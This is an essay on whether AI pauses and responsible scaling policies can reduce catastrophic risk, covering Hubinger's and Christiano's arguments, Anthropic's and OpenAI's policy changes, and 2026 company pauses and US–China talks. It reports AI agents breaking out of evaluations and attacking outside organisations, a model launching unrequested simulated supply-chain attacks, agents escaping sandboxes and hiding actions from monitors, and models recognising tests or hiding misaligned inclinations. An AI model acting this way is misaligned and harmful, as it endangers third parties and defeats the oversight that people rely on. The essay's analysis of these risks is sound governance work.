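For these reasons, a limit on computation alone would only slow AI progress. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* makes the same point about any cap on training computation, even one below what developers commonly use. MIRI would address this by also restricting research, which could preserve the limits for much longer if it worked. But a few researchers with ordinary computers are much harder to notice than a data centre. Scher and colleagues accept that a small group might work unobserved on a different kind of AI, and that their agreement would fail if an approach that needed far fewer chips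 succeeded. The agreement would probably fail within years without the research restrictions, and even with them, the remaining risk depends heavily on whether intelligence agencies can find small secret projects.

### When would it be safe to resume?

Most people who want a pause expect it to end, partly because a halt also delays the benefits of AI, but they haven't agreed on how to decide when it should end. Karnofsky's "negligible" risk is a demanding standard, and nobody has worked out how to measure it. The conditions in MIRI's draft are more concrete, but someone would still have to decide what counts as a consensus or a record of success.

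In the comments under his 2023 post, Christiano argued that developers and regulators would need consistent standards that identified more than 90% of unsafe systems, rather than a perfect test. One commenter thought 90% was too low, and pointed out that raising it would mean a longer pause. It might be too low because, if 60% of the systems developers submitted were dangerous and the test missed a tenth of those, 6% of all submissions would be dangerous systems that passed.

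The same commenter thought that a strong international treaty, even if it came into force, would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe only from about 60% to about 50%. One reason was that treaties are hard to enforce. The other was that the outcome depends largely on how much time and effort alignment takes. If alignment is easy, developers may solve it without a treaty, and if it is extremely hard, a few more years won't be enough. In March 2026 the commenter edited the forecast to say that they no longer agreed with it, but gave no new figure.

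The reasoning is still useful because it shows how a strong treaty could have a small effect. Suppose there is a 40% chance that developers will solve alignment without a pause, a 10% chance that they need ten extra years, and a 50% chance that they need longer. Suppose also that failing to solve it leads to catastrophe. The risk is then 60% without a pause and 50% with a ten-year pause. These numbers are invented to match the forecast, and they assume that the pause ends after ten years even if nobody has solved alignment. If governments kept the pause until somebody had, the remaining risk would depend on how long they could maintain it and whether they could recognise a solution. So a pause with a good resumption condition could reduce the risk much more than a pause of fixed length, but only if governments maintained it for long enough.

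Christiano was more optimistic, and strongly disagreed that a pause of many years, with about a thousand times more effort going into the problem, would do little to reduce the risk. The commenter had first guessed that this much extra effort would remove no more than about 5% of the risk, but later raised this to perhaps 20%. Christiano also thought that even if nobody solved alignment, a good enough understanding of the danger would give the world perhaps a 50% chance of holding off for many years, during which new technologies or institutions might change the situation. Both were relying mostly on intuition, and the commenter asked whether anyone knew of a proper analysis of how hard alignment was likely to be.

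Christiano was optimistic partly because AI systems might be able to do much of the research themselves, under extreme but achievable caution. If so, a pause of several years, such as the one in Plan S, might be long enough. Scher and colleagues accept that this could work but call relying on it an irresponsible gamble, because the first systems able to help might not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones might not be safe to use. They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but still not be enough. They prefer an agreement that allows for a long halt, which leaders could shorten if the research went well. They also acknowledge that a government might come to believe that someone else was secretly close to superintelligence, and would then have to decide whether to keep to the agreement or abandon it and try to get there first.

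## Can scaling policies be enough?

A strong pause has to hold back every developer, possibly for decades. A scaling policy restricts a developer only once its models become dangerous, so it is easier to accept. But it works only if the tests detect the danger in time and the developer follows the policy even when doing so is expensive. Hubinger didn't think the first company policies would be enough, and in 2023 he described how they might become sufficient.

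### Hubinger's route from company rules to law

In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Hubinger called his plan one story of success, not a prediction. In it, companies first make promises, which governments then turn into law. Meanwhile, researchers develop what he called understanding-based evaluations. To pass one, a developer would have to show that it understands a model's internal workings well enough to rule out dangers such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing other aims.

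| Step in the story | State by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies promise to stop scaling at stated capabilities until they meet stated safety and security targets | Partly done. Several companies have policies, but Anthropic no longer promises to stop whatever its rivals do |
| Governments use these policies as the basis for hard regulation | Partly done. Some laws build on the policies |
| Researchers work out how to do understanding-based evaluations | Not done |
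| Governments require developers to pass one before they scale past models that might be able to take over | Not done |
| Developers pass, or stay blocked until they can | Not done |

The second step has gone further than many critics expected. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, company policies have served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. But Hubinger wanted rules that would block a developer from scaling. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still only proposing a law with compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, which suggests that American law did not yet require them.

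Hubinger gave several reasons for starting with companies. Governments are good at dealing with an industry in which 80% of the firms have accepted a safety standard and 20% are continuing without it, because the remedy is obvious. Early successes also give advocates more influence. Finally, companies and governments accept strict rules more readily when the rules apply to future models, because they would rather give up future value than present value.

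This last reason also makes the promises fragile. In 2023 the strictest rules applied to models that nobody had built, so companies gave up little by agreeing to them. As those models get closer, the same rules start to reduce current revenue, and companies can change rules they wrote themselves. Laws are supposed to be in place before this happens. At the start of 2025, a commenter looking back at Hubinger's post no longer saw a likely path to 80% of companies having reasonable policies if AI progressed quickly. They thought that policies enforced through international regulation could be "pauses done right", but that voluntary policies were not.

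The third step is the hardest to schedule. Hubinger wanted every policy to leave an explicit gap for the safety tests for the most dangerous models, since nobody knew how to write them. If researchers never learned how, developers would stay blocked and would have to move people and money from scaling to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. His plan could therefore survive the research failing, as long as somebody made developers stop at the gap. One critic worried that companies would instead fill the gap with whatever tests they had, and that regulators would accept this because the companies were doing everything practical. Hubinger agreed that this was a serious concern.

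Control, which means using restrictions and monitoring to stop a model from causing harm even if it tries, may be a less demanding way to fill the gap. A commenter from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy, thought researchers were not close to showing that a model wouldn't attempt harm. But the commenter thought they were much closer to showing that it couldn't succeed under such safeguards. Control might then support "barely acceptable" safety arguments for AI of around human ability, in the commenter's view, with a 1–5% chance of doom per year, while these systems sped up some safety research more than thirtyfold. Over five years, the total risk would be about 5% at the low end and 23% at the high end. That risk could be worth taking if the research succeeded quickly, but relying on control for long wouldn't be safe.

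### Would a very good policy cut the risk tenfold?

Christiano made the boldest claim for scaling policies in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He believed that a very good policy, implemented effectively, could bring "perhaps a 10x reduction" in risk. He expected clearer signs of danger before a catastrophe, and thought realistic requirements would then lead developers either to manage the danger or to pause when their protections were plainly inadequate. His main worry was whether developers would adopt good policies and carry them out.

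The commenter who had forecast only a small benefit from a strong treaty called the tenfold claim "wild", again because so much depends on how hard alignment is. They thought even perfect tests would probably lead to a pause of only a few years, and estimated that the reduction would be closer to 1.15-fold.

If the risk without any policy is 20%, a tenfold reduction leaves 2% and a 1.15-fold reduction leaves about 17%. By the 3% bar in the earlier example, Christiano's policy is sufficient and the commenter's falls far short.

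Part of the gap came from different readings of "very good". The commenter had pictured something like the 95th percentile of the policies one could realistically hope for. Christiano explained that he was "absolutely imagining international coordination to regulate AI development", with export controls on countries that refused to join. If alignment turned out to be extremely hard, the policy would require a much longer pause. He thought this would still take much less political will than an immediate global moratorium, because it would come after evidence of danger, but he didn't know whether it would be feasible even then. His policy is a conditional pause, which starts when a stated danger sign appears and ends when a stated safeguard is in place. It would apply to nearly the whole world, so its tenfold reduction shouldn't be combined with the chance that a few companies publish their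 own policies.

The commenter had also argued that few interventions of any kind have such large effects. Someone replied with examples from regulation, including Wikipedia's figure that the rate of fatal workplace accidents is about 17 times lower in the Netherlands than in the United States. The replier didn't know how much of the difference was due to worker protection rules. The commenter accepted the general point, withdrew the argument and raised their estimate to about 1.25-fold.

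The commenter thought their biggest remaining disagreement with Christiano was over how much a pause of several years and a thousand times more effort would help. Christiano thought a world that had halted a $10 trillion industry over safety would put vastly more work into the problem than today's world does. The commenter doubted that even this would let people reliably tell whether a system near or above human ability was safe. The commenter also expected other problems during a long pause, such as countries withdrawing or people steadily improving models whose weights were already public. Christiano replied that a very good policy would restrict public release according to what a model could do, so he wasn't convinced that publicly released models would be a relevant risk.

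A simple formula shows what a tenfold reduction requires. Let w be the chance that warning signs appear in time, c the chance that developers and governments respond and keep responding, and s the chance that the response then averts the catastrophe. The share of the risk that the policy removes is:

share removed = w × c × s

A tenfold reduction means removing 90% of the risk, so if the three chances are equal, each has to be about 97%. Christiano said his figure mainly reflected the first chance, assuming a very good implementation. The commenter mainly doubted the third. Their revised guess that the extra effort might remove about 20% of the risk fits their 1.25-fold estimate, because removing 20% of a risk divides it by 1.25.

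Christiano's estimate holds only if s is very high. Suppose that w and c are both 100%, and that holding off for many years counts as averting the catastrophe. Christiano gave a 50% chance of holding off if nobody solved alignment. For s to reach 90%, the extra research would then need about an 80% chance of success, with holding off averting the catastrophe in half of the remaining 20% of cases. Christiano was sympathetic to the idea that more than a tenth of the risk comes from cases where AI has to be built in a fundamentally different way. He thought strict rules might make the dangerous methods impractical and push developers towards other ones. That is possible, but it would be difficult because the people writing the rules don't yet know which methods are safe.

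He didn't think even a tenfold reduction in risk was enough. He wrote that it would be reasonable to complain that companies causing a 1% risk of extinction are not "responsible", and that a more pessimistic person might expect a risk of catastrophe above 10% even if every developer had a very good policy.

### Dangers nobody has tested for

Several critics objected that a model could pass every test in a scaling policy and still be dangerous in a way nobody had thought to test. In the thread under Hubinger's post, one critic wanted good tests for the known problems and also strong evidence that no unforeseen problem could cause a catastrophe. If the risk from unforeseen problems was too hard to estimate, the critic thought developers should pause until they could estimate it. The critic expected policies to leave this requirement out because nobody could write a clear test for it.

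A commenter under Christiano's post compared the situation to training on the test set, the mistake of letting a program practise on the questions that will later measure its ability. If researchers fix every problem they know about, their success is little evidence of how they would handle unknown problems. The commenter wondered whether researchers should keep some known problems secret from the people who design safety measures. A measure that solved a problem its designers had never heard of would deserve more confidence. This wouldn't rule out other problems, but it would test whether safety measures work beyond the cases they were built for.

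Hubinger's answer was the understanding-based evaluation. A developer that really understood its model would know if something was wrong, even if no other test covered it. This is a good answer in principle, but it depends on unfinished research. Hubinger also thought it mattered little which dangerous capabilities the early tests measured, since most such capabilities should rise together. Someone replied that once companies are trying to pass, they will suppress the abilities in the tests, and the untested ones may then no longer rise and fall with them.

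Christiano accepted that unknown dangers were a valid reason for concern, but he didn't think critics could shift the burden of proof by declaring that it had shifted. Telling a government that something unknown might cause a catastrophe wouldn't be enough to make it act. A company that lists what it will do, instead of just promising to be safe, gives people something to examine and criticise. He would personally have voted for stricter protections on any system bigger than LLaMA, a language model that Meta released in 2023. But the decision wasn't his, so he would state his view and then look for a workable compromise.

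This answer is mostly about feasibility. It explains why unknown dangers are a weak argument to make to a sceptical minister, but doesn't make those dangers less likely. The commenter replied that concrete rules could leave everyone overconfident, and that regulation would then adapt only to each newly discovered problem. They also thought Christiano had enough influence to try to change the decision-makers' minds before settling for a compromise.

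### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause

Christiano worried most about how scaling policies would be implemented, and Anthropic's policy has the longest record of implementation. The commitment to pause in its first version applied even if rivals were careless. Anthropic wrote that it would not be acceptable for its models to pose a catastrophic risk just because other companies' models did.

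The second version, of October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards but added an exception. If another developer passed a dangerous capability threshold, or was about to, and its actions posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards, on the grounds that this would add little to the danger. In March 2025 Anthropic also dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in its record of changes that dangerous capabilities don't naturally arrive in discrete levels. That may well be true, but nothing else had required the company to write the missing rules by a particular point.

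Version 3.0, of February 2026, removed the general promise to pause. Anthropic now lists the measures it plans to take regardless of what other companies do, and separately those it thinks the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. It won't commit to taking the second set unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do useful safety research.

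The two sets differ most for AI that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that developers of such systems show that using the model or stealing its weights wouldn't make anyone, including teams backed by the most capable states, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It also recommends protection against a developer's own staff, including the chief executive. Anthropic's own plan includes ambitious security research, extensive logging of its AI development and outside review of its risk reports, but the company says it can't guarantee the safety of AI this advanced by itself. So by Anthropic's own account, its policy isn't sufficient unless other developers do more too.

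Some commitments to delay remain, in an appendix about competitors:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, it will delay as needed to match them.
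- If a competitor introduces a better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which is when competitive pressure is strongest. The first also expires easily. If Anthropic were four months ahead and needed ten months to make its systems safe, it would no longer have to wait once rivals caught up.

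Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then, explained the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and took significant responsibility for it. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned all along that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But he said it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", or giving up its ability to change course, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. He had pushed for the change for about a year because he thought the apparent promises were distorting the company's incentives and planning. He hoped that achievable public goals would lead to more safety work.

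A commenter under the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagreed, arguing that the text had clearly presented the promise as unconditional and that Anthropic could have said directly if it had always depended on other companies. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. In the policy's first version, Anthropic refused to use other companies' models as an excuse, which supports the critics' reading. Karnofsky is right that Anthropic could always change the policy, but that is the best reason not to rely on such a policy without a law behind it.

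The new version did add some outside scrutiny. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, and external reviewers comment publicly on whether its reasoning is sound. Since an April update, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has had the power to approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic notes that another April update made clear it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate, though this does not commit it to pausing. In November it used that freedom to put off the early training of its next model by six weeks, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports.

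### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

The highest danger level in OpenAI's scaling policy, the Preparedness Framework, is Critical. In February 2026 OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution. On 7 August it announced it couldn't rule out that its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, would be Critical. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026).

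On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had crossed the threshold. It restricted the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Two days later it began releasing Astra to selected organisations, and paying ChatGPT users were due to get it within days. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks.

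This is roughly how an if-then commitment should work, at least on paper. Such a commitment takes the form "if a model can do X, we will have Y in place or not proceed". OpenAI noticed the danger before release, held back some work and limited access. But the protections have to be good enough, and OpenAI decides whether they are. Its first Critical model came only about seven months after its first High one, which isn't long to design and test much stronger protections.

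The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. Nobody had asked it to, and the targets were outside its assignment. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs. The attacks were simulated, and the public version might not do the same. Still, the results show how much depends on the filters, which a thief who stole the weights could leave out.

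It also matters that nobody asked for the attack. Hubinger's 2023 sketch required confidence that a model able to cause a catastrophe wouldn't try to. A Critical cyber rating doesn't necessarily mean that a model could take over, so his rule might not apply to Astra. But if a future model could take over and behaves like this in tests, restricting who can use it won't be enough, because it would already be dangerous inside the company.

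### Do the tests still measure what the policies need?

Anthropic's original policy relied on a safety margin. Its tests were meant to give warning early enough that a model's effective computing power, a measure that also counts improvements in algorithms, could grow sixfold before the model became dangerous. After a year, Anthropic reported that it had not designed one set of tests to establish this margin and that its techniques couldn't predict the margin with confidence. Some tests had also left out basic ways of improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic judged that these shortcomings had posed minimal risk, and replaced the fixed margin with a more general requirement to show that a model was far enough from each threshold.

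In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that this was getting harder to rule out confidently and took more subjective judgement than it would like. So it also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. This was a sensible precaution, but it makes part of the argument depend on what a model is inclined to do rather than what it can do. Hubinger had written in *RSPs are pauses done right* that nobody yet knew how to test a model's inclinations reliably.

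Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes this kind of argument at length. It argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The evidence includes experience with earlier models, deliberate attempts to train misaligned ones, and an assessment of the current models' behaviour. Anthropic lists among the limitations that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their capabilities or inclinations might change suddenly with scale.

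A model that recognises tests is a bigger problem for safety evaluations than for capability evaluations. It can hide an ability only by failing on purpose, which fine-tuning can often expose. But it can hide a dangerous inclination just by behaving well when it detects a test, as a safe model would. More tests of the same kind don't help much if the model recognises those too. Researchers would need tests that the model can't distinguish from real use, or a way to check its aims by examining its internals.

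Testing itself has also become dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. A policy that depends on testing for dangerous abilities therefore needs secure places to test a model before anyone knows how dangerous it is.

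Outside review can catch some errors, though reviewers mostly depend on the same kinds of evidence as developers. METR questioned the methods in Anthropic's risk report but agreed that the risk was low, according to a heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. That agreement is mildly reassuring about the models of 2026, but it is weaker evidence that the same methods would detect the first model whose risk isn't low.

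That model might arrive soon. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which summarises a TechCrunch story, reports that Anthropic told investors it may soon reach its own threshold for sharply accelerated AI progress. Anthropic also admitted that it hadn't always recognised a significant acceleration immediately and might not in future. Its policy sets the threshold at roughly twice the 2018–2024 pace of AI progress. At that pace, each six-monthly risk report would have to cover what used to be a year of progress.

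A policy that checks one model at a time can fall behind in this way even if each check is good. Anthropic acknowledged in an October roadmap that rules against deploying dangerous models may also need to address how quickly development proceeds (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026). Scripps News reports that the company has since introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones. Two weeks gives the company time to run more tests, but probably not to invent a new kind of test if the existing ones have stopped working.

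## How feasible is a pause or an enforced slowdown?

Anthropic's two-week wait is one of several limits that AI companies put on themselves in 2026. This is a real change from 2023, when the big developers ignored an open letter asking for a six-month pause. But stopping some of one company's training for a few weeks is much easier than getting every developer, in at least two rival countries, to hold back for years, as most pause advocates want. That would take willing companies and governments, enough public support to keep them willing, and a way to check that nobody is cheating.

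### The pauses of 2026

| Company and month | What prompted it | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July | Deployment-focused reinforcement learning of its latest models | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, September | A research model got limited internet access through a configuration error | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days |
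| Anthropic, November | No incident; the company wanted better security and alignment first | Pretraining of its next generation of models | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's September pause ended on 1 October, but the company didn't disclose this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its own defences. The agents found ways to escape their sandboxes (closed environments meant to contain them), move between systems and reach the live internet, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. OpenAI fixed the flaws and barred internet access before it resumed training. So even an 11-day pause can be useful if a company knows what it wants to fix.

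It's less clear that the repairs were good enough. METR and Redwood Research, which had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, found several other weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but that they hadn't verified the fixes. OpenAI had set the condition for resuming and also judged whether it had met that condition.

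Anthropic's pause covers pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, when a model gets its basic abilities from a very large body of data. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The company has also held back the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests, improve. Dozens of technical staff have moved from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others, including some of the most senior capabilities leads, are following. Moving those people may matter more than the delay, because they could stay in their new jobs after training resumes.

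The delay would probably give the world very little extra time. Using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, Eli Lifland of that forecasting group estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of only two to three days later, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues while pretraining is delayed. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged in his essay that smaller-scale internal research would make up for some of the delay, but by no means all of it. Amodei also called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both men could be right, since a delay can remove much of a company's lead without giving the world much more time to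 prepare.

A sceptical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know the pause had happened. Outsiders never saw the original date and won't see the day pretraining starts. In a filing of 26 October, before its shares went on sale, the company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month. A false statement there could have legal consequences, so the blogger believes Anthropic did delay something. However, the company kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November.

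Investors don't seem to have minded the delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, eleven days after a stock market debut that raised $81 billion. This is weak evidence, because funds tracking a set of global share indexes had to buy the stock that same day, according to Tech Trenches. But it suggests that a company can announce a short pause without its share price collapsing. Investors might react differently to a year-long pause while rivals kept training.

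### What the companies are asking for

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which said that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks (quoted in Reece, 2026). According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and the modesty of the request may explain why so many employees of competing companies could sign it.

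Two months later, Amodei asked for an actual slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His reasons were that AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and that the swarm of agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a badly aligned group of them would do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same inclinations could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

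He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thought that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Some pause advocates would reply that the world could have used three years to write treaties and build inspection systems, neither of which required better models.

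Amodei's plan had three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

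Anthropic committed to the first step. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need "to pace the frontier" and promised evaluators the same access, while Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right (*‘We must slow the pace’*, Financial Express, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the general direction. Mark Zuckerberg was less enthusiastic and implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

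By the end of November the requests had become more specific. Amodei's proposed federal law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block training or releases that posed an unacceptable risk. It would also make companies wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios story, reports that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, with companies proving their safeguards before each new threshold. Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Microsoft AI chief Mustafa Suleyman saw "no path forward without regulation".

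The waiting period is the easiest of these to quantify. Lifland's model assumes, generously, that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Under those assumptions, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait, if kept up throughout, would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. The later milestone is delayed more, presumably because each delayed model also delays the models it would have helped to build. Lifland stresses that these medians come from very wide distributions. Judging by the medians, a fairly dull administrative rule could delay automation by months rather than years, which is still far longer than the delay from a headline-making pause in pretraining.

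None of this amounts to an agreement. The companies see the same problem, but Amodei would limit how quickly models help to build other models, and OpenAI would limit how capable they become. The day before Amodei published his November essay, as Constantin notes, Google DeepMind credited a leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement, which is the process Amodei most wants to slow.

Even the first step, which was the easiest because a company could take it alone, has run into trouble. The blogger thezvi reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies haven't given evaluators everything an employee would see, partly to protect their intellectual property. He still thinks it's good that they let evaluators in at all.

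### Why don't the companies just agree to slow down?

Any AI company could stop on its own, but Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety staff in September, says many of his former colleagues feel that they can't. They fear that if their companies stop, less conscientious people will take their place, but that by continuing they risk taking part in enormous harm, as AP's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) reports. A joint slowdown would remove this dilemma, but American competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to produce less, so Amodei wants the government to consider waivers. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, also cite the profits at stake and resistance from the White House as obstacles.

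David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, explains the companies' enthusiasm differently. He calls Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies are asking for rules whose fixed costs they can afford and smaller competitors can't. Ya Libnan reports that he was particularly concerned about the many small, customised models that businesses use. His objection is reasonable if every rule applies to every model, but much weaker against a law that covers only the frontier, where the companies are all large. The companies' motives also matter less than the terms of the proposals, because a waiting period would slow Anthropic's own research whatever its chief executive hopes to gain from it.

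It is less clear whether the companies would support anything stronger. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. thezvi wants him to say whether a pause that included every relevant country would be desirable. If he says yes, then he opposes a pause mainly because he expects others not to join, and evidence that they would join should change his mind. If he says no, diplomacy won't win his support. He has promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible, but he hasn't explained what would convince him.

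Some of his staff might go further. Ya Libnan reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones entirely. Companies need these people, so their views carry some weight. But Anthropic now also has shareholders, who presumably invested hoping for growth.

Another problem with Amodei's plan is that if only American companies slowed down, they could lose their lead before the slowdown ended. He would like an extra year or two, but he estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He wants to extend the lead by restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, protecting models from theft, and preventing Chinese companies from distilling them without permission, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI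 development* explains. Those measures might be enough for a one-year slowdown, especially if followers learn less once the leader slows, as they do in Gan's model. A slowdown of two years or more almost certainly requires China to slow down as well. Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small, so on his view an international deal is probably necessary.

### Governments have mostly agreed to talk

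On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump calls all AI "super intelligence" because he dislikes the term "artificial intelligence".) The signatories agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, and Amodei notes that the Accord also recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. But nobody can enforce it in court, and it doesn't limit how fast anyone trains models. Ya Libnan reported that by early December there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

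In a speech in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump called AI almost entirely positive, with some negative aspects that people need to handle very carefully. He then said that the United States opposes any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it, as Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports. This is a very direct refusal for anyone campaigning for a treaty, although it leaves room for rules that Trump regards as American.

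China's president, Xi Jinping, sounded more willing. On the same day he called on both countries to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a state newspaper. His remarks didn't commit China to slowing anything down, and governments often find it easy to favour a restriction that their rival has already rejected.

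The US and China have begun a process. In September they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both countries' announcements, which are nearly identical, except that Washington wrote "SI" where Beijing wrote "AI". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, before the November summit, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange their best practices for testing advanced models before release. It reports that he also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between them.

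Accounts of what the summit achieved differ. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims that the leaders agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent, after returning home, described a narrower agreement, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. His account is safer to rely on because he took part in the trip. Such an agreement may prevent some disasters, but it would not limit how fast a country could train larger models.

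Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. Export controls lengthen the American lead, which makes it safer for American companies to slow down alone. They also give China a reason to suspect that any proposed limit is another way to hold it back, though a China that can't buy enough chips might find a mutual limit more attractive. Nobody has tested which of these two effects on China is stronger.

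Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that a fourth meeting was expected in Miami in December. An analyst quoted in the article thinks both sides may prefer easier subjects, such as farm trade, where they can show results and build trust. Starting with those subjects would be a sensible way to prepare for a difficult agreement on AI if there were plenty of time.

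### The laws that already bind

Some governments have passed binding rules. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The European Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act imposes broadly similar duties.

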